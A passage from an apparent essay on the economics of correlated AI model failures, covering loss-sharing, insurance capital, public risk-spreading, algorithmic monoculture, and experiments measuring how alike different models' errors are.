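Without sharing, Ann's expected utility is ½√4 + ½√1 = 1.50, whatever the correlation between her losses and Bob's. With equal sharing, they have $4 each if neither loses, $2.50 each if one does, and $1 each if both do. Independent losses give these outcomes probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so each person's expected utility is

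¼√4 + ½√2.5 + ¼√1 ≈ 1.54.

If their losses always coincide, the middle outcome never happens, so expected utility is again 1.50 and the agreement gains them nothing. When the correlation ρ is between 0 and 1, expected utility is about 1.50 + 0.04(1 − ρ), so every increase in correlation makes both of them worse off.

Ann's utility still depends only on her own money, but her money now depends on Bob's luck too, so correlation affects her micro risk. The original comparison of policies A and B held micro risk fixed, which is no longer possible once people share losses. In a large population that shares everything, policy B leaves each person with almost exactly $2.50, for a utility of 1.58, while policy A still gives each person an even chance of $4 or $1.

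A planner can then be averse to aggregate risk without overriding anyone's preferences, and without limiting the Pareto principle as Al-Najjar and Pomatto had to. Everyone prefers B, and would still prefer it if it raised the chance of loss from 50% to as much as 58%. A planner who accepted those worse odds would be choosing what everyone prefers, and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities would also be higher for B.

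Sharing losses also removes the equality argument for policy A. Fleurbaey's criterion favoured A because B divides the population into winners and losers. If the winners compensate the losers in full, everyone ends up equal under both policies, and his criterion ranks B first as well.

The strength of this aversion depends on how large the losses are compared with people's wealth. In the earlier example, 10,000 users each have a 1% chance of failure in a year. The table shows the most that a user with square-root utility would pay per year to be rid of this risk if each failure costs $10,000. In the last column, half of each user's risk comes from a fault that hits everybody.

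| Each user's wealth | No sharing | Full sharing, independent failures | Full sharing, shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $142 | $100 | $121 |
| $100,000 | $102.60 | $100.00 | $101.30 |

The expected loss is $100 in every case, and anything above that is the cost of bearing risk. Sharing removes nearly all of this cost if failures are independent, and about half of it under the shared fault. For users with $100,000, the cost that remains under the shared fault is only $1.30 a year. They would accept the shared model if it lowered their chance of failure from 1% to 0.98%, which reduces their expected loss by $2. Square-root utility represents fairly mild risk aversion, and a more cautious user would pay more to avoid the risk. Even so, a planner should give up much accuracy for independence only if losses are large relative to people's means, or for some further reason such as overloaded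 repair services.

### How much money a pool needs

An agreement to share is worth only as much as the money behind it. Suppose the 10,000 users form a pool that will pay every loss in full, and they want to be 99.9% sure that it can meet a year's claims. If failures are independent, their number has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so the pool needs enough for about 131 failures, or $131 a head. (This uses the bell-curve approximation. The exact figure is $132.)

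If half the risk comes from a shared fault with a 0.5% chance of occurring in a year, the pool can reach that level of confidence only by holding enough to pay everyone in the same year, which is $10,000 a head, or $100 million. Each user would have to deposit everything they stood to lose, and would do as well to keep the money in a savings account. If holding money in reserve costs 5% a year in lost returns, the reserve costs less than $7 a head each year with independent failures and $500 with the shared fault, which is five times the expected loss it covers.

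A small change in the safety standard can reverse the comparison. At 99% confidence, the pool needs about $124 a head for independent failures but only about $69 for the shared model. This standard allows the pool to run out of money in one year out of 100, and the shared fault takes up only half of that allowance, so the pool doesn't have to hold enough to cover it. In the other years, the shared model has half as many failures, which lowers its claims. At 99.9% confidence, the shared model is about 76 times as expensive to insure as independent failures.

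A pool that held $131 per member when the shared fault struck could pay each victim about 1.3 cents per dollar lost. Borch warns that an insurance contract is illusory if the company cannot meet its obligations. A user who paid this pool $100 a year for supposedly full cover would have a policy worth about $51, because it would cover the individual half of the risk and almost none of the shared half. The user would be unlikely to notice, since the pool would pay promptly in 199 years out of 200.

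Using three models with independent faults lowers the reserve to about $3,400 per person. At the 99.9% level, the reserve must still cover the failure of one model, but two failing in the same year is unlikely enough to ignore. The saving is considerable, although the pool still needs about 26 times as much as it would if copies failed independently.

### Finding someone outside the pool

Users who can't insure one another against a shared fault may be able to pay outsiders to bear the risk. Cass, Chichilnisky and Wu (1996), in *Individual Risk and Mutual Insurance*, show how an economy can use mutual insurance to pool individual risk and Arrow securities, which pay a fixed sum if a specified event occurs, to spread collective risk. This combination can achieve an efficient result with far fewer contracts than a market that has a separate claim for every pattern of losses. For example, if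 ten users may each suffer a loss or not, there are 1,024 possible patterns. If the users' risks are linked only by whether a shared fault is present, two securities and a set of mutual insurance policies can replace the 1,024 claims.

The price of outside cover depends on what else goes wrong when the claim arrives. In the simplest case of Borch's 1985 model, in which utility functions are quadratic, his formula for the premium amounts to

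premium = expected claim + Cov(claim, total claims)/*T*,

where *T* is the market's total risk tolerance, measured at its expected wealth. If the 10,000 users are the only source of claims, the second term is about 5,000 times as large under the shared fault as under independence. Outsiders with other kinds of business increase *T* and so bring the premium down. Borch complained that actuaries generally looked only at the first term, the risk considered by itself.

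Reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, can also cover many unrelated disasters with the same capital. Suppose a reinsurer covers 100 pools like this one, each exposed to a different, independent fault. In any year, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at most four pools will suffer their fault, so the reinsurer needs only about $450 of capital per person instead of $10,000. This saving disappears if all 100 pools use the same AI model.

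Investors could supply still more capital, since even a severe hurricane destroys only a small fraction of the world's financial wealth, but they supply much less than they could. *The market for catastrophe risk* compares eight explanations and finds the most compelling to be that imperfect capital markets and the market power of established reinsurers restrict supply. Jaffee (2006) likewise treats imperfections in capital markets as a key reason why private cover fails. Froot cited an estimate that American insurers had about $239 billion of capital in 1996, when a single disaster could easily cost more than $50 billion and the same capital had to support all their other policies.

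A pool can also build up reserves in years without large losses. If the 10,000 users each paid in $200 a year towards the shared fault, they would have $10,000 each after 50 years, ignoring interest. The chance that the fault would appear before then is about 22%. If they paid only its fair price of $50 a year, they would need 200 years, and the chance of a fault in that time is about 63%. Saving works well for moderate losses but protects only slowly against a rare loss that hits every user at once, especially when the technology may change greatly within a decade.

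Insurance companies face further obstacles to saving in this way. According to *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, accounting rules stopped them from setting up reserves against disasters that had not yet happened, and tax law gave them no incentive to do so. Managers also feared that holding a lot of cash would attract a takeover. According to the paper, these capital problems are more important than the usual explanations for missing insurance, such as customers knowing more about their risks than the insurer does. A proposal published by The Hamilton Project would encourage insurers to hold larger reserves and would have the federal government auction catastrophe reinsurance.

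### Spreading a loss across a nation

The state can use taxes to spread losses among people whom no insurer could sign up. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued in 1970 that a government can therefore often ignore risk when it evaluates a public investment. Their explanation, quoted in Gardner's *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (1979), is that the government spreads each risk over many people. The argument does not require many projects whose gains and losses offset one another.

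The mathematics is simple if everyone is alike. Suppose *n* taxpayers divide an uncertain net return *Z* equally, each has other income *x*, and each has absolute risk aversion *a* (the inverse of risk tolerance). For small shares, the total cost of the added risk is approximately

*a* Cov(*x*, *Z*) + *a* Var(*Z*)/(2*n*).

The second term shrinks as the number of taxpayers grows. For example, if a project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 million, and 1,000 taxpayers with square-root utility and $100,000 each share it, the risk costs them about $2,500 in total. If a million such taxpayers share it, each stands to gain or lose $1 and the total cost is about $2.50.

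The first term does not shrink, because it doesn't contain *n*. Arrow and Lind removed it by assuming that the return is independent of the rest of national income. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, points out that Arrow and Lind stated this condition themselves, but that many people have since read the theorem as a reason to treat all public projects as safe. A fault in an AI model on which much of the economy relied would lower incomes in the same year that its victims needed help, so the condition would not hold.

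The second term may not shrink either. Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, observe that the theorem doesn't cover projects whose scale has to grow with the population, such as an electricity grid. A widely used AI model has the same feature. If a shared fault costs each user $10,000, a country with twice as many users has twice the loss, and each person's share is still $10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a fault that hits everybody, though it does apply to one that hits 10,000 people in a country of 100 million, where full compensation would cost each citizen a dollar.

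Foldes and Rees point out that if the government passes on a gain or loss by changing the rate of income tax, the effect on each person depends on their income, which can destroy the independence that the theorem requires. They conclude that the theorem's conditions hold only in extremely restricted circumstances. They also note that the tax system could create a negative correlation between a project's benefits and people's incomes, which would make the project more valuable to people who dislike risk.

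That last possibility favours spending on precautions. Economists measure a project's link to the economy by its beta, the percentage change in its net benefit when total consumption changes by 1%. France requires evaluators to discount a project's future benefits at 1.2% a year plus 2% times its beta, and Gollier says it is the only country whose rate depends on the project's risk in this way. At those rates, an expected benefit of $1 million in ten years is worth about $730,000 today if the project's beta is 1 and $890,000 if its beta is 0. If its beta is −1, so that its benefits are largest when the economy does badly, it is worth about $1,080,000. Gollier's examples of projects that should have a low rate include earthquake-resistant construction and extra capacity to treat patients in a pandemic. Backup systems that would keep hospitals running through a failure of their AI model seem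 to belong with them. Gollier estimates that using a single rate for all projects causes a welfare loss of between 15% and 45% of consumption, but these very large figures come from a model calibrated to financial markets and depend heavily on the rare disasters it includes.

Governments can also borrow after a disaster and spread repayment over decades. Private insurers find this hard, because new customers can avoid paying for old claims by going elsewhere. Cummins (2006), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, still favours a limited role for the state. Cummins thinks a federal scheme may be appropriate for the largest terrorist attacks, if it charges a premium so that it doesn't drive out private cover. Cummins cites America's flood insurance programme as a warning, because it had failed to cover most property owners exposed to floods and was in severe financial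 difficulty.

### When the loss is too large or too widespread

Insurers and governments can't pay out more than the total resources available. If each of the 10,000 users has $8,000 and a shared fault destroys $10,000 worth of each one's business, the users can't cover the loss however they divide it. People also limit what they will give up for others. *Pareto-Optimal Risk Exchanges and Related Decision Problems* (1978) extends Borch's theorem to companies that refuse to contribute more than a fixed amount to the others' losses. What each company ends up with then depends on who lost as well as on the total loss.

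A limit like this may reduce expected utility only slightly when losses are independent. If Ann and Bob will each pay the other at most $1, instead of the $1.50 that would make them equal, their expected utility is about 1.537, compared with 1.541 under full sharing. Limits do much more damage when they apply to the largest losses. Borch notes that insurers usually cap what they pay for liability and often for medical expenses, which leads customers to complain that their insurance doesn't work when they most need it.

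When everyone is exposed to the same fault, no outsider is left to sell protection. The reinsurer with 100 pools needed so little capital because at least 96 of them would be unharmed. If reinsurers, banks and tax offices depend on the same model as the people they are supposed to help, the fault reduces their ability to pay just as it creates the claims.

Even then, people may gain something from sharing losses if they differ in wealth, exposure to the fault or attitude to risk. Suppose Ann has $4 and Cara has $100, both have square-root utility, and a shared fault would cost each of them $3. On her own, Ann would lose 75% of her money. Under any efficient agreement, the two would divide their total in fixed proportions, so each would have about 6% less with the fault than without it. In return, Ann would pay Cara when there was no fault. Rich countries and firms could insure poorer ones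 that rely on the same model in the same way.

### Harm that money cannot move

Borch's condition assumes that members can transfer whatever they have lost. Ann and Bob can divide a loss of money, but if one of them dies because of bad medical advice, no payment lets the other bear half of the death. Insurance can support the victim's family or pay to treat a severe injury, but it can't restore lost years of life or a family's deleted photographs.

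The argument that people who share losses will prefer independent risks does not apply to these harms. Each user's chance of dying is the same under policies A and B, with or without insurance, so users who care only about their own survival have no reason to prefer either. A planner who prefers B to avoid mass death faces the choice Al-Najjar and Pomatto describe, and may have to override what individuals want. The argument still applies to consequences that others can relieve. A hospital with spare beds can save some victims of independent errors whom it would have to turn away in a mass failure, and survivors can look after a few orphans more easily than thousands. Such effects improve each person's own prospects under B, by an amount that depends on the kind of harm.

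Nagaraj and Lee assess this sort of risk by asking which combinations of safeguards would make an AI agent's risk acceptable, rather than by measuring it in money. Bank regulators, by contrast, can ask how much capital a bank needs against its possible losses. For irreversible harm, the acceptable combinations always include measures that prevent it, because a larger reserve does not make a death any less likely.

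### Insurance and carelessness

Sharing losses can also make them more common, because people take less care to avoid losses that others will pay for. Litan (2006), in *Panel Discussion*, argues that the more people expect the government to compensate them after a disaster, the less they do to protect themselves through measures such as bolting a house to its foundations in an earthquake zone. Relief money for rebuilding roads and other public works can also attract more people to dangerous places.

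Suppose each of the 10,000 users could spend $30 a year to have someone check the model's most important answers, and that this would cut their chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. The check reduces a user's expected loss by $50, so an uninsured user will buy it. A user in a pool that shares all losses equally pays the whole $30 but gets only half a cent of the saving, because the other 9,999 members get the rest. If every member skips the check for this reason, each pays an average of $100 a year for losses, instead of $80 for losses and checking combined.

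Insurers' usual remedy is a deductible, an amount the customer must bear before the insurance pays anything. Arrow showed that full cover above a deductible is also the best contract for a cautious customer if premiums are proportional to expected payouts plus a margin. In the example, though, users would have a financial reason to buy the check only if the deductible exceeded $6,000, which would leave them bearing most of a $10,000 loss. The pool could instead require members to have their answers checked, if it could find out whether they did.

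A deductible makes less sense for a shared fault, because users can't inspect the weights or delay an update. The developer can, so making it pay at least part of the loss gives the incentive to the party that can act on it. This incentive only covers losses up to the developer's own wealth. A company worth $20 million loses $20 million whether its model does $100 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to reduce damage above $20 million.

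Users control which model they rely on. A pool that followed Borch's formula would charge more to users whose losses tend to coincide with everyone else's, giving them a reason to consider a less popular model. Under a flat premium, a user who switches to a slightly less accurate model with independent faults bears the extra errors alone but shares the benefit of lower correlation with the whole pool.

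## Why sensible individual choices can put everyone on the same model

Users who pay a flat premium, or none, have good reason to choose whichever model fails least often. Each user who joins the most popular model also makes a possible mass failure slightly larger, but the added harm falls almost entirely on other people. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it can leave a group worse off even when every member chooses well.

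### Two firms and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the standard model of this problem, which doesn't involve a sudden fault. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

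For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the probability that a human produces that ranking, and multiplies the probability that the algorithm produces it by 0.46. This is the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. The human then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

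| | Rival uses its human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236 each, less than the 1.241 they would each have got if each had used a different, less accurate human.

The damage comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the algorithm's second choice, who is worth 1.000 on average. A human evaluating the remaining candidates afresh would choose someone worth 1.029 on average. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, because it has an even chance of hiring first, and the algorithm's first choice is worth 1.472 compared with the human's 1.429. But a firm that adopts the algorithm also takes the best candidate away from its rival more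 often, and it has no reason to consider its rival's loss.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove the general result from two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in each is better on average than the second choice. The second is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the humans. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm will then prefer a human, because the human's ranking is independent of the rival's. If the algorithm improves until that firm does equally well with either, the firm would do better with a human if its rival used one too, because the rival's ranking would be less accurate. Both firms would therefore be better off with humans than with the algorithm. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each firm strictly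 prefers it, but together they are still worse off than with humans. Braess's paradox is a similar effect in traffic, where opening a new road slows every driver down.

The losses in these examples are small. The loss is about 0.5% in the example above and about 4% in one from Kleinberg and Raghavan. In another of their examples, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an independent one of equal accuracy. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the humans, everyone gains from sharing it.

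*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing their own ranking methods hire people worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible plan, however many firms and methods there are. The proof divides the people each firm would hire under that plan into two groups. Some have already been hired by another firm when the firm's turn comes, so their value isn't lost. The rest are still available, so by switching to the method the plan gives it, the firm could hire someone at least as good on average. One of the two groups must account for at least half of the plan's total value. The result requires that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Without that condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

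### When everyone chooses the safer model

Suppose, in a similar game about failures, that model A has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that hits all its users, and model B has a 1.2% chance. Damage is the square of the share of the population hit, because help runs short when many people need it at once. If users care only about whether their own model fails, they all choose A, and expected annual damage is 1% × 1² = 0.0100.

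If half the users used B instead, and the faults were independent, the chance that only A fails would be 0.988%, that only B fails 1.188%, and that both fail 0.012%. A single failure hits half the population and does a quarter of the maximum damage, so expected damage falls to 0.0056 of the maximum. However, an average of 1.1% of users are hit instead of 1%, which is one more user in every thousand.

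If B fails whenever A does, the same split is worse in both respects. There is still a 1% chance that everyone is hit, plus a 0.2% chance that B fails alone, so expected damage rises to 0.0105. Between these extremes, the even split does less damage than putting everyone on A if B fails in fewer than 90% of the cases where A fails. If B fails in half of them, expected damage is 0.0080. The case for variety therefore depends on how much different models' failures overlap, which only experiments can establish.

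Who bears the extra damage also matters. Suppose victims bear it themselves by waiting in a queue that grows with the number of people hit. A user who stays on A with everyone else has a 1% chance of joining the longest possible queue. A user who moved to B alone would have a 1.2% chance of being hit, but would then almost never face a queue. Users who understood this would move until about 45% of them were on B, the split that also minimises expected damage. The externality appears when the extra damage falls on other people, such as taxpayers or patients whom a full hospital turns away, or when users see only the failure rates.

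Users who want to avoid the crowd still have to choose differently from one another, which may be difficult if AI models choose for them. In Chong, Khor and Ismady's *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026), 11 AI agents repeatedly picked one of two sides, and the less popular side won. Some agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro agent had a small and noisy advantage, two or three had none, and six did worse than their weaker opponents. Giving each agent a private random number to help it choose differently from the others didn't restore the advantage, and few choices followed the number. A simple shared rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the losses probably came from copies acting alike. This was a small pilot with one pair of models.

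### The objections to shared algorithms

Hedden and Raghavan examine the main objections to algorithmic monoculture, mostly in hiring, and conclude that it is less of a problem than critics suppose. The most common objection is that it shuts some people out entirely. According to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), if every company uses the same deterministic system and the same criteria, an applicant will get interviews everywhere or nowhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next, and that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share a system.

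Critics can object instead to who is left out. A single algorithm is more likely than 90 separate ones to rank all the members of an ethnic group at the bottom. But with separate algorithms, even someone whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either system could be more likely to exclude a group, depending on the algorithms' biases, and that discrimination may be easier to find in a single algorithm. They also doubt that giving more people some chance makes separate algorithms fairer. If fairness calls for giving one candidate a 90% chance and another a 10% chance, hiring the first comes closer to that than tossing a coin.

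Rejections do cluster on the same people. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed records of about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, pymetrics recommended against 4% every time, more than independent decisions would produce. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The records don't show who eventually found work, so they are compatible with Hedden and Raghavan's point about the number of jobs.

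Hedden and Raghavan find that there are arguments from agency both for and against a shared algorithm. A shared algorithm would leave rejected applicants unable to improve their prospects only if it ignored things they can change, such as their education. It might encourage applicants to game it, raising their scores without becoming better candidates, because they would all be aiming at the same target. But applicants can also game one firm's separate test, and an algorithm that averaged many different scores would be harder to game than any one of those scores.

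*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) shows how valuable independent judgement can be. In its model, many firms want the same applicants, and each makes an offer to anyone whose estimated quality is above a cutoff. If the firms' estimates are independent, an applicant gets a job when their highest estimate clears the cutoff. As the number of firms grows, this almost perfectly separates the better applicants from the worse ones, however noisy each estimate is, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. If the firms share one estimate, adding more firms does not reduce its errors. Applicants may still prefer a shared estimate on average, because anyone who clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice.

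Hedden and Raghavan reply that separate evaluators make many of the same mistakes, and that firms can profit by finding good candidates whom their rivals overlook. They also point out that one algorithm could combine all the separate estimates. In their simulations, this combined algorithm selected the best candidates, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. They concede that collecting all that information may be impractical.

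The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If the first few recruiters skip a good candidate's profile, a platform that always shows whoever looks best may never show that candidate again. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when everyone picks what looks best so far, several groups with separate records are more likely than one group with a shared record to gather enough information in the long run to identify the best option. Platforms can reduce the problem by experimenting deliberately, and variation in users' tastes also reduces it.

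### Which points carry over to accidents

The reply about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to accidents, where the number of people harmed can change. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can increase when the number isn't fixed. For instance, if every film-award jury used the same ranking, one actor could win every award. They leave medicine to future work.

The ceiling that Kleinberg and colleagues proved doesn't apply either, because it relies on one firm hiring the people another firm misses. In the two-model example, expected damage is 1.8 times the minimum when everyone chooses model A. If there were eight more models like B, all with independent faults, an even split among the ten would lower expected damage to 0.0013, less than a seventh of what it is when everyone chooses A.

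Market forces also give less protection here than in hiring. A firm profits from finding a candidate whom others missed, but a user who avoids a fault gains nothing extra when it hits everyone else, unless help is scarce or the others are competitors. The argument about gaming is more serious when it involves an attacker. With ten equally popular models, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can reach a tenth of the users instead of all of them. The objection about learning is also stronger here. Firms that can't all hire the same person have to try lower-ranked candidates, but any number of patients can follow the same recommendation.

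Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion of combining algorithms applies well here. Suppose that every question goes to A, B and a third model with the same failure rate as B, and users act on the majority answer. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least two models fail in the same year is about 0.04%. Everyone would be hit in that case, but expected damage would be only 0.0004, compared with 0.0039 if each model served a third of the users. Each user's risk would also fall, from 1% to 0.04%. But combining models takes about three times as much computing, and it works only if software, itself a shared component, can tell whether two answers agree. If the models tend to fail together, voting does no more good than splitting the users.

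### Training models to fail differently

A developer might try to create variety by training several models on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how well this can work. The goal is to train *k* models that are each accurate but unlikely to all be wrong about the same case.

Whether training more models helps depends on where the errors come from. Training involves random choices, so two models trained on the same data can differ. If a model gets a case wrong because of those choices, retraining it with different ones may correct the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all *k* models being wrong can then shrink exponentially as *k* grows. Their theorem requires a training method that usually gets the case right and whose answers depend little on which sample of data it received.

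Retraining doesn't help if the problem is in the data. Suppose one person in 1,000 reacts unusually to a drug, and the dataset covers 1,000 randomly chosen people. The chance that it includes nobody with the reaction is about 37%, and in that case no model trained on it has any evidence of the reaction. Bringing that chance below 1% takes about 4,600 people, and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 6,900. Cohen and colleagues prove that some learning problems unavoidably require extra data. Reducing the chance of a joint error to γ may take the amount needed for ordinary accuracy multiplied by a factor proportional to log(1/γ). The logarithm grows slowly, so this may be feasible where more data exist, but it offers little help with situations that haven't happened yet.

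With a fixed amount of data, training two models on separate halves can produce fewer joint errors than training one model on all of it and using it twice. The benefit is smaller if both start from the same pretrained model, as many commercial products do. Suppose one pretrained model in ten has a defect that gives each product built on it a 50% chance of getting a certain case wrong, and the other nine cause no errors. Any single product is wrong 5% of the time. Two products are both wrong 0.25% of the time if they start from separate pretrained models, but 2.5% of the time if they start from the same one. These results concern yes-or-no classification, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that generate text to later research.

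### Who could correct the externality

Individual users and firms are badly placed to prevent reliance on the same model. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), firms that build on the same few models share a dependency that no single firm can see or remove on its own. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) adds that few organisations can afford to build their own systems. New suppliers don't necessarily help. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example in which two platforms use different models until a third model arrives that is strong for everyone. Both platforms switch to it, and users are worse off on average because it serves minorities less well.

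An organisation that chooses for many people, such as a hospital group or a ministry, can assign different models to different users. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, calculates how much this might reduce average quality. The study considers software that recommends fertiliser for Moroccan cereal farms, and it treats errors common to all the farms using one model as doing collective harm that grows with the square of the total error. A planner divides the farms among the three most accurate models without letting the average error rise by more than 10%. If the models' common errors are independent, the modelled loss falls by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop, and the most accurate model still serves 57% to 92% of farms. Dividing the farms equally would raise the average error by 23% to 99%. When the correlation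 between the models' common errors is 0.5, the division with the 10% limit reduces the loss by only 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 it brings no reduction. Belgaid assumed the correlations and the weight on collective harm, so the percentages illustrate the trade-off and don't predict what farms would gain.

Where users choose for themselves, a regulator could influence their choices through price. In the two-model example, suppose each failure costs the user $10,000, so B's higher failure rate costs its users an extra $20 a year. The regulator could add a surcharge to A equal to $40 a year multiplied by A's market share. If everyone used A, the surcharge would be $40, and users would switch to B until A's share fell to half and the surcharge to $20. This even split would cause extra failures costing an average of $10 per user per year. With independent faults, the split would be worthwhile if a failure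 that hit everyone did more than about $2,250 of damage per user beyond the users' own losses.

Financial regulators are the most likely to try such measures, because they already require the largest banks to hold extra capital. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends caps on reliance on shared models and a charge that rises with reliance, based on that capital requirement. It also recommends using different models for monitoring, since monitors built on the same model would share a blind spot. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) derives a tax on AI use that increases with concentration and is highest in calm periods, when reliance builds up.

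A cap or charge based on market share could easily do harm. If B fails whenever A does, limiting A to half the market raises expected damage by 5% and affects one more user in every thousand. A better charge would depend on how often models fail together. Regulators can get market shares from sales figures, but mass failures are too rare to show which models share faults. Regulators would have to estimate that by giving different models the same tasks and comparing their mistakes.

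## Experiments on how alike models fail

Researchers have compared models' mistakes on exam questions, programming problems and simulated trades. Copies of one model usually fail most alike, followed by different models from the same company and then by models from different companies. The gaps are often small, and on one task models from rival companies agreed about as often as copies of a single model.

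### Copies of one model

Random word choice can lead two copies to answer the same question differently. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested whether this randomness makes copies act independently. The researchers put four copies of a model in a group and had each decide, without communicating, whether to participate. The group's goal was for a third of its members to participate. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of random digits unrelated to the task.

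When each copy had its own identifier, the results were close to those of independent choices. When all four shared an identifier, about a third of copies still participated overall, but all four made the same choice in 91% of the groups running OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Independent choices would have been unanimous in 19% and 22% of groups, respectively. The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and participated when it fell in the lowest third of its range.

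Ezaki and colleagues scored each group by the squared difference between the share that participated and one third. If copies participate at an average rate of one third, the variance formula implies that a correlation of ρ multiplies the average score of four copies by 1 + 3ρ. The shared identifier multiplied it by 3.5 to 3.8, so ρ was between about 0.83 and 0.93.

Random word choice therefore did little to separate copies that shared an identifier. Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently helped only partly. GPT-6 Sol's groups were still unanimous 61% of the time and Gemini's 69%, compared with the 18% and 40% expected if the copies had chosen independently. Giving the copies different identifiers didn't always help. When the four identifiers began with the same timestamp, as those in many databases do, at least 93% of copies participated instead of a third.

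However, copies don't always act together. GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time when the prompt contained no identifier, only slightly more than the 33% expected by chance. The three models that can run without reasoning stopped following the identifier when reasoning was switched off.

In a more practical task, the models had to pick about 1% of customer requests at random and send them to a human reviewer. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol chose 17, all of them among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the range. Someone who checked only the number selected would see little wrong. But a second copy would probably pick nearly the same requests, so adding copies would catch little that the first one missed.

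Programs written by the same model also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. Each model made five attempts at each combination, for a total of about 200,000 programs. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared which of the remaining tests each pair of programs failed.

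The measure is a Z-score, which is the number of tests that both programs failed minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation. It equals ρ times √(*T* − 1), where *T* is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem, the average score of 2.04 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.7. That figure covers only programs that passed the basic tests and then failed something else, so it can't be generalized to all programs.

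Two programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher on average than two by different models, a difference of about 0.12 in ρ. Using the same style of prompt changed ρ by only about 0.01, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. Rewording a request therefore did little to make the failures less alike. Asking the same model again also gave little protection. Voting among three programs by one model achieved only 27% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 24%.

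Copies of a model that see the same false information can push a price further from its true value than random traders do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulated markets in which copies of one model traded one stock alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the copies had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the stock's true value as their share of the market grew. In another version, every copy saw eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When copies made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

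The copies placed orders in the right direction only 42% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The non-neutral comments also told the copies to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow bad instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

### Different models from one company

If two models from one company share training data and methods, they may share faults even though their weights differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. By contrast, ρ depends on whether both models are wrong but not on which wrong answers they give, so two models that seldom miss the same question could have a low ρ and still give the same wrong answer whenever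 they both miss one. Agreement on wrong answers matters most when people use one model to check another, because two different wrong answers at least reveal a problem.

Among 349 models that answered 12,032 questions, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Among 71 models that answered another set of 14,042 questions, coming from the same company raised it by only 2 points. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers calculated how each model's differences from a human's ratings correlated with those of other models. Coming from the same company had an effect of about 0.02 on this correlation, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

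Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured ρ directly. They tested how 15 models from five families (lines of related models) judged whether each of a fixed set of claims was true. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average ρ between models' errors was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families.

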